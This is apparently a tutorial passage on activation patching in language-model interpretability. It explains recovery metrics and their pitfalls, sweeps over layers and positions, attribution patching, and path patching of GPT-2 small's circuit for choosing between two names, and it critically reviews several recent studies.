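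Measuring probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. In GPT-2 small, two attention heads in the last two layers lower the right name's score. When Zhang and Nanda changed which name was repeated, the right name's average probability in the corrupted run was 0.03, so a patch could reduce it by at most 0.03. Their cutoff for detecting a harmful head was a reduction of 0.027. Patching one of the two heads produced a reduction of only 0.022, so that head went undetected. They detected both heads with the margin, which has no lower limit, and with KL divergence. When they then replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the original right name's probability was 0.0005, and they detected neither head with probability but still detected both with the margin.

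Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing many metrics, since this takes little extra work once the model has run. When the metrics disagree, they trust the margin most.

### When damage looks like recovery

The margin's main weakness is a false positive. In the corrupted run, the model strongly favours the wrong answer. A patch that merely disrupts the model tends to flatten its output, and the wrong answer's logit has the furthest to fall. The margin then moves towards zero, although the patch has carried over nothing about the right answer. If it reaches zero exactly,

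R = −m_corrupted / (m_clean − m_corrupted)

If a patch only does damage and moves the margin to 0, clean and corrupted margins of +3 and −3 give R = 0.5, which can look as if the site holds half of the relevant information. Lopsided margins can be more misleading. The same patch scores 0.83 with a clean margin of +1 and a corrupted margin of −5, but 0.17 with margins of +5 and −1. A recovery score is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also reports the two unpatched margins.

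The remedy is to plot each answer's logit separately, after subtracting the mean over the vocabulary. A patch that carries the clean answer usually raises that answer's logit and lowers its rival's. If only the rival's logit falls, as in the row of the example where "John" drops by 3, the cause may be damage, or it may be a component that influences the choice by suppressing the wrong option.

Probability is useful here because damaging the model is unlikely to make the right answer much more probable. The flip rate also helps, because although damage can bring the margin close to zero, there is no general reason for it to push the margin past zero towards the clean answer on many pairs, unless the model's default answer happens to be the clean one.

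### Averaging over prompt pairs

Recovery is a ratio, so it becomes unstable when the clean and corrupted margins are close. If they differ by only 0.1, a patch that shifts the margin by 0.5 has a recovery of 5. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025), which uses the same formula on Qwen2.5-7B, handles this by dropping pairs with small denominators. In one task, this left 229 of 256 pairs. The cutoff can change the average considerably, so it should be fixed before anyone looks at the patched results.

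The result also depends on whether we average the recoveries of individual pairs or divide the total movement by the total gap. For example, if a patch moves the margin by 3 on a pair with a gap of 6 and by 1 on a pair with a gap of 0.2, the recoveries are 0.5 and 5, and their mean is 2.75. The second method gives 4 / 6.2, or about 0.65. It weights each pair in proportion to its gap, so a pair can't dominate the result just because its gap is small.

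Miller and colleagues ran into this problem when they re-examined the set of attention heads that Wang and colleagues had proposed for the two-name task. Wang and colleagues had averaged the margins before dividing, and found that these heads reproduce 87% of the model's margin. Computing a percentage for each sentence and then averaging gave much higher values, with a few sentences scoring in the tens of thousands of percent.

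Even a stable average can hide large differences between sentences. In Miller and colleagues' tests, scores for the middle half of the sentences spanned up to 50 percentage points, and scores were consistently higher when the right name came second than when it came first. They argue that a good average may partly reflect very high scores offsetting very low ones, and they recommend also reporting the worst case.

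A single patch can have opposite effects on different prompts. If restoring a head gives R = 0.4 when the right name comes first and −0.4 when it comes second, R averages to zero over a balanced set of prompts and the head appears irrelevant. Splitting the results by name order, or by answer letter in a multiple-choice test, reveals the effect.

A mean recovery of 0.6 is ambiguous too. The patch may have moved every pair 60% of the way, or it may have worked completely on 60% of the pairs and had no effect on the rest. If the clean and corrupted margins are +3 and −3, the patch flips the answer on every pair in the first case and on only 60% of them in the second. Reporting the flip rate beside the mean therefore distinguishes the two cases.

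## Sweeping layers and positions to find where the choice is settled

A single patch tests one state. In a sweep, researchers repeat the patch at every layer and position and arrange the recoveries in a grid, with a row for each layer and a column for each token. The grid can show at which layer the deciding information moves from one token to another.

### Running the sweep

For one prompt pair, in the denoising direction, the procedure is:

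1. Run the model on the clean prompt. Store the residual stream at every position after every layer, and record the margin.
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and record the margin.
3. For each layer l and position i, run the corrupted prompt again. After layer l, overwrite the residual stream at position i with the stored clean state, let the remaining layers finish, and record the new margin.
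4. Convert each margin to recovery.

For noising, the two prompts swap places. The researcher then averages the grids over many prompt pairs. If the pairs differ in length, the columns have to stand for token roles, such as "repeated name" or "last token", because the tenth token may be a name in one prompt and a verb in another.

With L layers and T positions, a sweep takes L × T + 2 forward passes per pair. The sentence about Mary and John has 14 tokens, so a sweep of GPT-2 small takes 12 × 14 + 2 = 170 passes. The first nine tokens are the same in both prompts and can be skipped, which leaves 62 passes. A sweep of a model with 32 layers and a prompt of 500 tokens would take 16,002.

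Restarting each run from the patched layer saves about half the computation in a sweep, because a patch changes nothing in the layers below it. A researcher can also reduce computation by sweeping only the changed token and the decision token, or by patching every fourth layer first and then filling in the gaps where recovery changes. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with the residual stream and moving on to smaller components once it is clear which region matters.

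### A six-layer example

In a hypothetical example, a six-layer model has a margin of +4 on the clean prompt and −4 on the corrupted prompt. The prompts differ in one word, some way before the decision token. The table gives the margin after each denoising patch, with recovery in brackets.

| State patched after | Decision token | Earlier token with the differing word |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | −4 (0) | +4 (1) |
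| Layer 2 | −4 (0) | +4 (1) |
| Layer 3 | −3 (0.125) | +3 (0.875) |
| Layer 4 | +2 (0.75) | −1 (0.375) |
| Layer 5 | +4 (1) | −4 (0) |
| Layer 6 | +4 (1) | −4 (0) |

Between layers 3 and 4, recovery rises from 0.125 to 0.75 at the decision token and falls from 0.875 to 0.375 at the earlier token. Since only attention moves information between positions, layer 4's attention heads probably carry most of the information across. The remaining recovery of 0.375 shows that later layers still use the earlier token's state. Layer 5 completes the transfer, after which that state no longer affects the choice.

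Patching the decision token after layer 3 restores its clean state but leaves the earlier token corrupted. Layers 4 and 5 then copy corrupted information into the decision token, and the margin ends at a low value, −3. The patch therefore measures what the decision token holds after layer 3 only to the extent that later layers leave it in place.

If both columns were near zero at some layer, the information would probably be at a third token, and the researcher would have to sweep all positions to find it. In rhyming verse, for instance, a model may hold its choice of word at an earlier token for some time. To check whether the state after layer 4 already favours one answer token, the researcher can apply the logit lens to the decision token at each layer and compare the two curves.

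Averaging over pairs can make a sharp transfer look gradual. If the information moves at layer 10 in half of the pairs and at layer 20 in the other half, mean recovery will stay near 0.5 for ten layers. Plotting a few pairs individually shows whether the transfer is sharp in each one.

### Results that hold by construction

The last row of the table would be the same for any six-layer model with these two margins, because after the last attention layer only the decision token's state affects the answer. A row for the encodings before layer 1 would also be fixed, at 0 for the decision token and 1 for the differing word. Recovery in each column therefore has to change somewhere between these two rows, and only the layer where it changes is informative.

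Patching every position after any single layer also gives a recovery of 1, because the remaining layers then receive exactly what they received in the clean run. The two separate recoveries after layer 4 add up to 1.125, which can happen when the model combines information from the two tokens nonlinearly.

### Where information is held and where a layer writes it

The residual stream at the decision token after layer 4 contains everything that layers 1 to 4 have added there. Patching it tests all of that at once. To test one layer's contribution, the researcher patches only the output of its attention heads or its MLP. In the notation used earlier, patching the attention output a(i, l) changes the state from

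h(i, l − 1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

to

h(i, l − 1) + a′(i, l) + m′(i, l)

where a′ is the attention output from the other run and m′ is what the MLP computes from the changed input. The accumulated state h(i, l − 1) stays as it was.

Patching the residual stream gives a curve that rises and remains high, because information that has reached the decision token usually stays there. Patching attention outputs gives a peak at the layers that write the information and little elsewhere. In the six-layer example, we would expect the attention patches to give a peak at layer 4, a smaller one at layer 5 and almost nothing at layer 6, even though patching the residual stream after layer 6 gives a recovery of 1.

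If patching the residual stream has a large effect but patching any single attention or MLP output has little, several layers probably write the information together, or later layers compensate for the change. Patching a few neighbouring layers at once can help distinguish these two cases. Someone who patches only the residual stream may conclude that the last layers compute the choice when they only pass it on.

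### What denoising and noising each imply

A successful denoising patch shows that the restored state is sufficient for the clean answer when everything else at that depth is corrupted. A noising patch that breaks the answer shows that the state is necessary when everything else is clean. Heimersheim and Nanda use two small circuits to explain why neither result implies the other.

Each circuit has components A, B and C, and only C connects to the output. Every component is on in the clean run and off in the corrupted run. In the AND circuit, C is on only if A and B are both on. Denoising A in the corrupted run turns A on, but B is still off, so C stays off and the output doesn't change. The same happens with B. In the clean run, turning off either A or B turns off C and changes the output.

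In the OR circuit, C is on if at least one of A and B is on. Denoising A is enough to turn C on, but noising A in the clean run doesn't turn C off, because B keeps it on.

| Circuit and direction | Patch A | Patch B | Patch C |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND, denoising | No effect | No effect | Restores the answer |
| AND, noising | Breaks the answer | Breaks the answer | Breaks the answer |
| OR, denoising | Restores the answer | Restores the answer | Restores the answer |
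| OR, noising | No effect | No effect | Breaks the answer |

Noising therefore finds the whole AND circuit in one sweep, and denoising finds the whole OR circuit. In a transformer, an AND can arise when a later head depends on an earlier one, and an OR when two heads do the same job, as with backup components. Patching A and B together also reveals the parts missed by patching each alone, but the number of pairs grows quickly, reaching 4,950 for 100 components.

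Their second example is a toy model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompts are random words. Noising shows that the head, the neuron and both words are all necessary. Denoising finds only the neuron, because restoring the head's output still leaves the wrong word in place of "Peace". Restoring the neuron's clean value is enough, since the model computed it from clean versions of everything before it. Denoising can therefore succeed at a site even if all the computation happened earlier.

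Suppose that after layer 2 the decision token holds a signal about which name to avoid, but the names themselves, which also differ between the prompts, arrive only in layer 4. Corrupting the token after layer 2 (noising) would break the answer, but restoring it there (denoising) would not be enough to recover it. Noising would therefore place the change at layer 2 and denoising at layer 4, and both would be correct. If the model held the same information in two places, denoising could show an effect earlier than noising. A researcher who runs only one direction would see only one of these layers and might assume the whole transfer happens there.

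Heimersheim and Nanda add that denoising usually detects too little and noising too much. Using prompts that differ only slightly reduces both problems, because fewer components have to be restored together and fewer unrelated ones can break the answer.

### Estimating the sweep with gradients

A sweep over individual attention heads or neurons can take far too many runs. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda described in 2023, estimates the effects of all the patches from one gradient calculation. For denoising, the estimate is

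effect ≈ (h_clean − h_corrupted) · ∂M/∂h

where h is the state at one site and the gradient shows how quickly the margin M changes with each entry of h in the corrupted run. The method takes two forward passes to record the states and one backward pass to compute the gradients. A backward pass costs roughly as much as two forward passes, so the total is about four, however many sites there are.

The formula is a first-order Taylor approximation, which models the margin as linear between the two states. This works for small changes but can be very inaccurate for large ones. Residual-stream patches are often large, so researchers mostly use the approximation for single components.

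Attention is a common source of error because the softmax function flattens when a head attends almost entirely to one token. Suppose a head divides its attention between two names, and the weight on "Mary" is 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). If a patch changes x from 6 to −6, the weight falls from 0.998 to 0.002, almost the largest change possible. But the gradient at x = 6 is only about 0.0025. Multiplying it by −12 gives an estimated fall of 0.03, about a thirtieth of the real effect, so the researcher would probably discard the head.

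One remedy is integrated gradients, which averages the gradient at several points between the two states. In the example of the two names, the average includes the steep part of the curve near x = 0, and with enough points it gives the correct change. *For What Reason?* therefore combines integrated gradients with attribution patching to score the connections between components. Each extra point requires another run.

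AtP*, a refinement of attribution patching that János Kramár and colleagues published in 2024, corrects two failures. To handle saturated attention, it recomputes the softmax with the patched activations and uses the gradient only for what follows. The second failure occurs when a component's direct effect on the output nearly cancels its effect through later layers. If the true effects are +2 and −1.5, modest errors in each could make the estimated total zero. AtP* repeats the backward pass, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time so that the cancellation doesn't hide the component in every pass, and then averages the absolute values of the estimates.

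Even a good estimate depends on the prompts. *For What Reason?* compares the 1,000 highest-scoring connections with and without worked examples in the prompt. The two lists shared 51% of their connections, but only 33.9% for sentences with negative verbs such as "breaks rules". The paper interprets the shared part as a stable core, but about half of the list or more changed with the prompt format. Attribution patching is therefore best used to choose candidates, which the researcher then tests with real patches on several formats.

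### Transfer layers in recent models

In the study of "so" and "yet", the flip came at around layer 15 of the 32 layers in LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, a little under halfway through the model. The study plots the effects but doesn't tabulate them, so the layer number is approximate.

Patching single-layer outputs gave the expected peaks. At the final token, attention outputs affected the answer only in some of the middle layers, and MLP outputs had little effect anywhere. The authors conclude that the later layers are passive, because swapping their activations cannot reverse the answer. This is reasonable for the attention outputs, but it cannot be true of the residual stream at the final token, where a late patch must reverse the answer.

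The change comes much later when an instruction forbids a word. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for one-word answers, such as the capital of France, with and without an instruction not to use the expected word. In 250 prompts with the instruction, Rana replaced the decision token's state with its state from the run without the instruction. The two versions of a prompt differ in length, but the decision token has the same role in both. The table shows the change in the probability of the forbidden word's first token. The model has 28 layers, numbered from 0.

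| Answer before the patch | Layers 0–17 | Layers 18–19 | Layers 20–23 | Layers 24–25 | Layers 26–27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model had obeyed | Less than 0.01 either way | +0.01 to +0.03 | +0.01 to +0.06 | +0.02 to +0.07 | +0.24 to +0.38 |
| Model had used the forbidden word | Less than 0.01 either way | −0.01 to 0.00 | −0.05 to −0.14 | −0.14 to −0.15 | −0.11 to −0.14 |

By construction, the value at layer 27 is the whole difference between the two runs, which was +0.38 when the model had obeyed. Patches up to layer 25 produced at most 0.07 of this difference, and the patch at layer 26 produced 0.24. The last two layers may still attend to the instruction's tokens and suppress the word again, even after a patch restores the decision token's state. The metric may also contribute to the late jump, since a steady change in logits can appear as a sudden change in probability. Patching one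 layer's attention output never changed the probability by more than 0.10, so no single layer's attention accounts for the suppression.

When the model had disobeyed, the patch lowered the forbidden word's probability on average. Rana takes this as a sign that naming the word had made the model more likely to produce it. But this average depends heavily on the sample. The 250 prompts were spread evenly over five levels of baseline probability, although 438 of the 624 failures in the full set came from the highest level. For failures at that level, the instruction lowered the probability slightly, from 0.94 to 0.86, so a patch at layer 27 would raise it by 0.08. The negative average comes from prompts where the word was less likely at baseline.

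Some researchers use patching only to decide where to measure. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, compared conversations with and without hints about the user's race, gender or age, each ending in a request for five films. They used patching to select the layers that carried the effect of the hints, then measured how much the state at the request's last token differed between the two conversations at those layers. This difference correlated with the change in recommendations, with a correlation of up to 0.87. Hints that the user was white did not significantly change the recommendations in any of the five models, and for these hints the correlation with the change in film descriptions was at most 0.34.

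### Patching in both directions at the decision token

If a state carries the choice between two answers, replacing it should move the model towards either answer, depending on where the new state comes from. Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, tested this in four models that accept speech. They gave the models recordings with matched wording but different intonation and asked, for example, whether the speaker had made a statement or asked a question. The models often answered wrongly even when a probe or the logit lens could recover the right answer from their internal states.

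Replacing the decision token's state at a late layer with the state from the other recording in a pair shifted the model's log-odds toward the other recording's label. In Qwen2.5-Omni, at layer 26 of 28, inserting the state from a question raised the log-odds of "question" by 1.15, and the reverse patch lowered them by 1.15. For angry and neutral voices, the shifts were +3.37 and −3.38. In Phi-4-multimodal, at layer 25 of 32, the shifts for questions and statements were +1.69 and −1.80. The same patches at layer 1 had almost no effect.

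The matching shifts are good evidence that the state carries the choice, since a patch that merely damaged the model would be unlikely to push it in opposite directions by the same amount. The experiment is weaker evidence of where the choice forms. At layer 1, close to the input, the decision token holds little information about the recording, and at layer 26, close to the output, its state determines nearly everything about the output. Both results are close to what the architecture guarantees, and the transfer could happen at any layer in between.

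Peng and Nuchged also patched all positions at the late layer. This should reproduce the other recording's answer exactly, so the average shifts in the two directions should be equal and opposite. Instead, they were +1.15 and −0.18 for questions and statements in Qwen2.5-Omni, and +3.19 and +1.65 in Phi-4, where both patches moved the model towards "question". Peng and Nuchged say such results are to be expected when many states change at once, and they take them as further evidence for the decision token. Misalignment is a more likely explanation, because two recordings of the same sentence rarely have the same length, so many states would end up at the wrong moment in the other recording or have no counterpart. If so, this control cannot show that the decision token matters more than the other positions.

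### A faulty patch in StableLM

A sweep can also go wrong in the code. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (Marín, 2026) ran models on questions with either the correct or an incorrect one-token answer appended. One question asks whether a patient on warfarin should take aspirin or acetaminophen. Marín patched states from the run with the correct answer into the run with the incorrect one and measured recovery of the correct token's logit.

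Recovery averaged about zero in LLaMA-2 13B and was small and erratic in Mistral 7B. In StableLM-2 1.6B, it was about 1 or higher at every layer, including the first, and averaged 1.38 on one group of questions. Marín traced this to the patching program, which matched the recorded states to the wrong layers because StableLM's code stores its layers under a different name. The program therefore patched states from near the end of the model into every layer, and those states already contained most of the answer. Marín excluded StableLM from the conclusions and released a corrected program that records and patches states through the same mechanism.

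Marín distrusts the result on the grounds that a patch at the first layer cannot restore the answer and that recovery cannot exceed 1. Neither claim is true in general. In this experiment, the two runs are identical up to the appended token, so their states before that token are identical too. Replacing the state at that token, at any layer, therefore turns one run into the other, and a correct patch would give a recovery of exactly 1 at every layer, including the first. The values well above 1 do indicate a fault here, because after a correct patch no difference between the runs remains that could push the logit beyond its clean value.

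By the same reasoning, the other two models, LLaMA-2 and Mistral, should also have shown a recovery of 1 at every layer if the program patched the appended token as described. Their values near zero suggest that it patched or measured something else, so they only weakly support Marín's conclusion that no single layer accounts for the model's preference between the two answers.

Tests with known results can catch such errors before the real sweep. Patching the decision token after the last layer should give the clean margin, and so should patching every position at a middle layer. If either test fails, the states are going to the wrong place. Running the model with no patch should reproduce the original output, and it helps to repeat this test after a series of patches. Rana's first version reused a stored state that earlier patches had altered, so each result could depend on the ones before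 it. The revised version starts every patch from a fresh run. Marín describes another error, in which the code that records states and the code that patches them call each other repeatedly. The program may crash, or it may finish and return invalid numbers without a warning.

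## Tracing a choice between two names to attention heads with path patching

Patching a single attention head shows whether it affects the answer, but not whether it does so directly or through later heads. Every later layer computes with the changed state, so the change in the margin includes whatever later heads do differently. A head that writes "Mary" into the output can therefore look the same as one that only causes a later head to favor "Mary".

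A head's direct effect reaches the logits without passing through another head, and its indirect effect passes through later heads. Suppose patching a head in layer 8 lowers the margin by 1. The patch may act entirely through a head in layer 9, or it may have a direct effect of +0.5 and an indirect effect of −1.5. (The two effects may not add up exactly to the total, because later layers are nonlinear.) Wang and colleagues designed path patching to separate these effects, and used it to trace GPT-2 small's choice between two names from the logits back to the repeated name.

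### Running a path patch

A path patch has a sender, which is the head under study, and a receiver. The receiver can be the final residual stream at the decision token, from which the model computes the logits, or the query, key or value input of a later head. A head's query comes from the position it writes to, and its keys and values come from the positions it reads. The match between query and key determines how much attention a position gets, and the value determines what the head copies from it.

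The procedure takes four runs:

1. Run the model on the changed prompt and record its activations.
2. Run it on the original prompt and record them again.
3. Run the original prompt again, giving the sender the output it had on the changed prompt. Freeze every other attention head at its original output, but let the MLPs and normalisation steps recompute. Save the value the receiver would now have.
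4. Run the original prompt once more, changing only the receiver to the saved value. Let everything after it recompute, and record the margin.

The difference between this margin and the original one measures the importance of the path from sender to receiver. Wang and colleagues averaged this difference over more than 200 prompt pairs. Their changed prompts contained three unrelated names, which removed both the original names and the repetition, so patching an important path should lower the margin. The first two runs can be reused for every sender, so testing all 144 heads takes at most 2 + 2 × 144 = 290 runs per pair.

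Freezing the other heads in the third run blocks every route through them but leaves routes through MLPs open, so a "direct" effect is one that reaches the receiver without passing through another attention head. For example, if a head in layer 5 writes a signal that an MLP in layer 8 turns into a preference for "Mary", this counts as a direct effect of the head. *Pathway to Relevance* (2025), which applies path patching to a model that ranks search results, describes a stricter version that freezes all other activations. Two studies can therefore report different direct effects for the same head and both be correct.

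Freezing the heads also confines the sender's effect to the position it writes to, since only attention moves information between positions. A head that writes at the second "John" has no direct effect on the logits at "to", even if the answer depends heavily on it. To find such heads, the researcher has to work backwards from the logits.

### The heads that write the name

Wang and colleagues first measured each head's direct effect on the logits at the decision token. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer number, then head number, both counted from 0) lowered the margin, so these heads normally raise it. Patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised the margin. Wang and colleagues named the first group Name Mover Heads and the second Negative Name Mover Heads.

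These results show that the heads affect the choice, but not how they do so. Wang and colleagues suspected that the Name Movers copy whichever name they attend to. On average, these heads gave 0.59 of their attention to the correct name. Across 500 sentences, the more attention a head gave a name, the more strongly its output favoured that name (correlation above 0.81).

Wang and colleagues also calculated what each head would write if it attended entirely to a given name. They took the residual stream at the name after the first layer's MLP, applied the weights through which the head copies information, and unembedded the result. A head's copy score is the share of cases in which the name appeared among the top five tokens. All three Name Movers scored above 95%, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The Negative Name Movers scored 98% on the same test with the sign reversed,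 compared with 12% for an average head, so they lower the logits of the names they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this helps the model avoid being confidently wrong, but did not test this.

### The heads that direct attention

If a Name Mover copies any name it attends to, the model's choice depends on what makes it attend to "Mary". The keys at the first "Mary" and the first "John" cannot contain the information that decides this, because those positions cannot attend to later words. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for heads that affect the Name Movers' queries, which the model computes at the decision token.

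Path patching identified heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. On average, they gave 0.51 of their attention to the second "John". Patching all four heads' paths to the Name Movers' queries at once moved the Name Movers' attention away from "Mary" and towards the first "John". Wang and colleagues named them S-Inhibition Heads, where S stands for the subject, the person who gives. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) reaches a similar account of head 8.6 by analysing the model's weights. In that account, the head detects the repeated name and writes a signal that suppresses names in the attention pattern of head 9.6.

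Such a signal could identify the name to avoid or the position to avoid. To find out which, Wang and colleagues returned to ordinary patching and replaced the outputs of all four heads together. They took the new outputs from sentences in which the repeated name, the order of the first two names, or both had changed. The table gives the resulting margins.

| Name in the signal | Original position | Position reversed |
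|---|---|---|
| Original repeated name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing only the position made the model prefer the wrong answer, while reversing only the name halved the margin. A simple sum fits all six results:

margin ≈ 2.31p + 0.99t

p is 1 for the original position and −1 for the reversed one, and t is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name. The average error is 7% of the baseline margin. Taking the signal from sentences with a longer opening left the margin almost unchanged (3.57 instead of 3.56), so the signal seems to encode the distance between the two mentions of "John" rather than the first mention's absolute position.

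### The heads that detect the repetition

The S-Inhibition Heads attend to the second "John" but pass on the position of the first, so an earlier head must have brought that information to the second "John". Path patching to the S-Inhibition Heads' values at that token identified four heads of two types. Duplicate Token Heads attend from the second "John" to the first, and Induction Heads attend from the second "John" to "went", the word after the first "John".

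Induction heads usually help a model continue a repeated sequence. If "A B" appeared earlier, they raise the score of "B" when "A" appears again. Here they supply the position of the earlier name instead. They depend on heads that copy information about each token to the position after it. Path patching to the induction heads' keys at "went" identified two of these heads, 2.2 and 4.11.

Wang and colleagues then patched the outputs of the Duplicate Token and induction heads. Reversing the position signal in these outputs lowered the margin at least 88% as much as the same change to the S-Inhibition Heads. Changing the repeated name but keeping its positions had less than 8% of that effect. These heads therefore supply the position signal. The weaker name signal probably comes from the token "John" itself, which the S-Inhibition Heads can read directly.

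The full circuit has 26 heads, including a few weaker ones and some that take over when the Name Movers are removed. These are 18% of the model's heads, but Wang and colleagues give the circuit's size as 1.1% of all head-position pairs, because each head counts at only one of about 16 token positions. The circuit doesn't explain the role of the MLPs. The model still did well when the researchers removed any single MLP after the first layer, but it failed when they removed all of these MLPs at once.

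### Two layers at which the name is settled

At "to", the S-Inhibition Heads in layers 7 and 8 determine which name the Name Movers in layers 9 and 10 attend to and copy. The choice is settled in layers 7 and 8 if "settled" means that the deciding information has reached the decision token, or in layers 9 and 10 if it means that the state at that token favours "Mary" over "John".

The prompt pair affects which of these a sweep finds. If the corrupted prompt changes only who gives the drink, restoring the decision token's activation after layer 8 should recover much of the margin, because the restored signal makes the Name Movers attend to "Mary". If the corrupted prompt replaces the names, recovery should rise only in layers 9 and 10, when the restored activation starts to contain "Mary".

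In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) studied the same task in six models, from GPT-2 Small to a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. Schiffman looked for a small set of directions in the residual stream that carries the choice, rather than for heads. Reversing these directions at the final token made the models choose the wrong name, but removing them left performance largely intact, so information about the correct name must also have travelled by another route.

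Schiffman then studied two sites together: the second mention of the repeated name, a quarter to half of the way through the layers, and the final token, about three quarters of the way through or later. On a scale where 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 is always reversed, changing the sign at either site alone lowered every model's score to below 0.07. Removing both sets of directions lowered scores to between 0.53 and 0.69. A linear map from the first site to the second, fitted without any patching, predicted 61–87% of the change at the final token after a swap at the repeated name. This supports the order of events Wang and colleagues described, but cannot separate their two steps at the decision token, because Schiffman treated that position as a single site.

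### Testing a whole set of paths

Wang and colleagues patched particular paths and looked for an effect on the margin. A list of paths found this way may still leave out much of what the model does. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) uses path patching to test the list as a whole. The researcher states which paths matter, changes the input to all the others, and checks whether the output stays the same.

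Take a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to a running sum:

G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each path to the output. Giving every path its own copy of x makes it possible to change one path's input without affecting the others. Suppose the hypothesis is that f₁ makes no use of what f₀ writes. With x′ as the input from another prompt, the researcher computes

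f₁(f₀(x′) + x) + f₀(x) + x

If the hypothesis is correct, the result equals G(x). In practice it rarely matches exactly, so Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues measure the average discrepancy U and compare it with T, the average change when every path receives the other input:

proportion explained = 1 − U / T

A score of 100% means the listed paths reproduce the original output on the tested inputs. The score can fall below zero if changing only the supposedly unimportant paths distorts the output more than changing the whole input does.

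"Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching" tests the usual account of induction heads in a small model with two attention layers and no MLPs. In the simplest version of this account, one head marks each token with the token before it, and an induction head then finds the mark that matches the current token. The paths in this version explained 28.2% of the effect, measured by discrepancies in the model's loss on the actual next token. On this scale, 0% corresponds to the claim that the model's two induction heads don't matter.

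Adding routes through first-layer heads that attend to the current token raised the score to 48.6%, and allowing matches on up to three recent tokens raised it to 55.2%. Examining individual words where the account failed suggested that one of the induction heads also favoured words that had appeared before, whatever came before them. Including paths for this behaviour raised the score to 73.5%. The simple account described a real mechanism but left out most of what the two heads contributed.

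Even a perfect score would show only that the listed paths are sufficient on the tested prompts. If ten heads each raise the probability of the same name and any six are enough to decide the choice, a hypothesis that lists any six will pass. Two paths can also appear unimportant in the test because their effects cancel on those prompts, though they might not cancel on others.

### Sentences that repeat both names

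Adding "Mary was happy" after "store" in the sentence about Mary and John makes both names appear twice before the answer. A model that chose by ruling out repeated names would have no name left. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 small still preferred "Mary" about 89% of the time. They then tested Wang and colleagues' circuit by itself, replacing everything outside it with averages. The table gives the margins, including those for a revised circuit with extra paths.

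| Mentions of the right name | Whole model | Original circuit | Circuit with extra paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The original circuit outperformed the whole model on the harder sentences because the test hid the second "Mary" from the circuit's heads for detecting repetition. Those heads receive information only from the second "John", since no other name appears twice in ordinary sentences. The test averaged everything outside the circuit, so the heads signaled only "John", the name that the model should avoid. In the whole model, head 8.6 attended about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary", but in the isolated circuit it gave "John" more than twice as much attention.

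Nainani and colleagues repeated the path patching on the new sentences. The same Name Movers and S-Inhibition Heads had the largest effects, and no new head had a large enough direct effect to be added to the circuit. Including paths from the extra mentions of "Mary" brought the circuit's margin to about 77–79% of the model's. They report that the revised circuits keep every head and path of the original and add only 10 or 20 paths. But they started from the original circuit, so the complete overlap is partly due to their method. The repeated path patching, which searched all heads, is better evidence that the model uses the same ones.

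### The order of the two names

Averaging over many sentences can also mix together different ways the model reaches its answer. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) largely confirms the circuit by decomposing the model's activations into finer features, but reports subtle differences depending on which name comes first. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026), Franco, Rohr and colleagues examined these differences by tracing a separate circuit for each sentence.

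Their method traces circuits without patching between prompts. For each head that attends strongly to a token, it searches for the smallest set of earlier signals whose removal would end that attention. When they grouped the traced circuits by similarity, the circuits from GPT-2 small formed two clear clusters, one for each order of the names.

Head 9.9, one of the Name Movers, received very different signals in the two clusters. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that Franco and colleagues describe as "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 writes a matching signal at "to", which makes 9.9 attend to "Kelly". When the right name comes first, this signal cannot identify it, and 9.9 relies on more general cues about repeated structure. A language model wrote these descriptions, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2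 small had descriptions that tested as fitting better than chance, but the difference between the two clusters does not depend on the descriptions.

The heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit therefore work on both name orders, but the information that directs them may differ between the two. A patch between sentences with different orders could replace one kind of signal with another, even though the same head uses both.

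### The same task in other models

In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues found that only a few heads directly affected the logits. Some of these heads did not attend to either name, so the larger model may not just repeat the smaller model's arrangement.

The evidence is broader for Pythia, a family of models with saved copies from throughout training. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) found circuits in versions with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used gradients to score the paths and path patching to check the types of head. Similar types of head appeared across model sizes. Individual heads could change roles during training, but the circuit's overall procedure stayed much the same.

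In GPT-2 small, heads that lower the score of names already in the text hurt performance, because they mostly suppress the right answer. In Pythia, Tigges and colleagues found that such heads help by suppressing the repeated name. Part of Pythia's choice therefore comes from heads that directly lower the wrong name's score at the decision token, in addition to any steering of attention towards the right name.

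Franco and colleagues also found that the circuits in Pythia 160M cluster by the wording of the sentence rather than by name order. Circuits may differ more in models that are not transformers. According to the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a 370-million-parameter Mamba model shifts information about the names one position forward and performs the key operations in its 39th layer.

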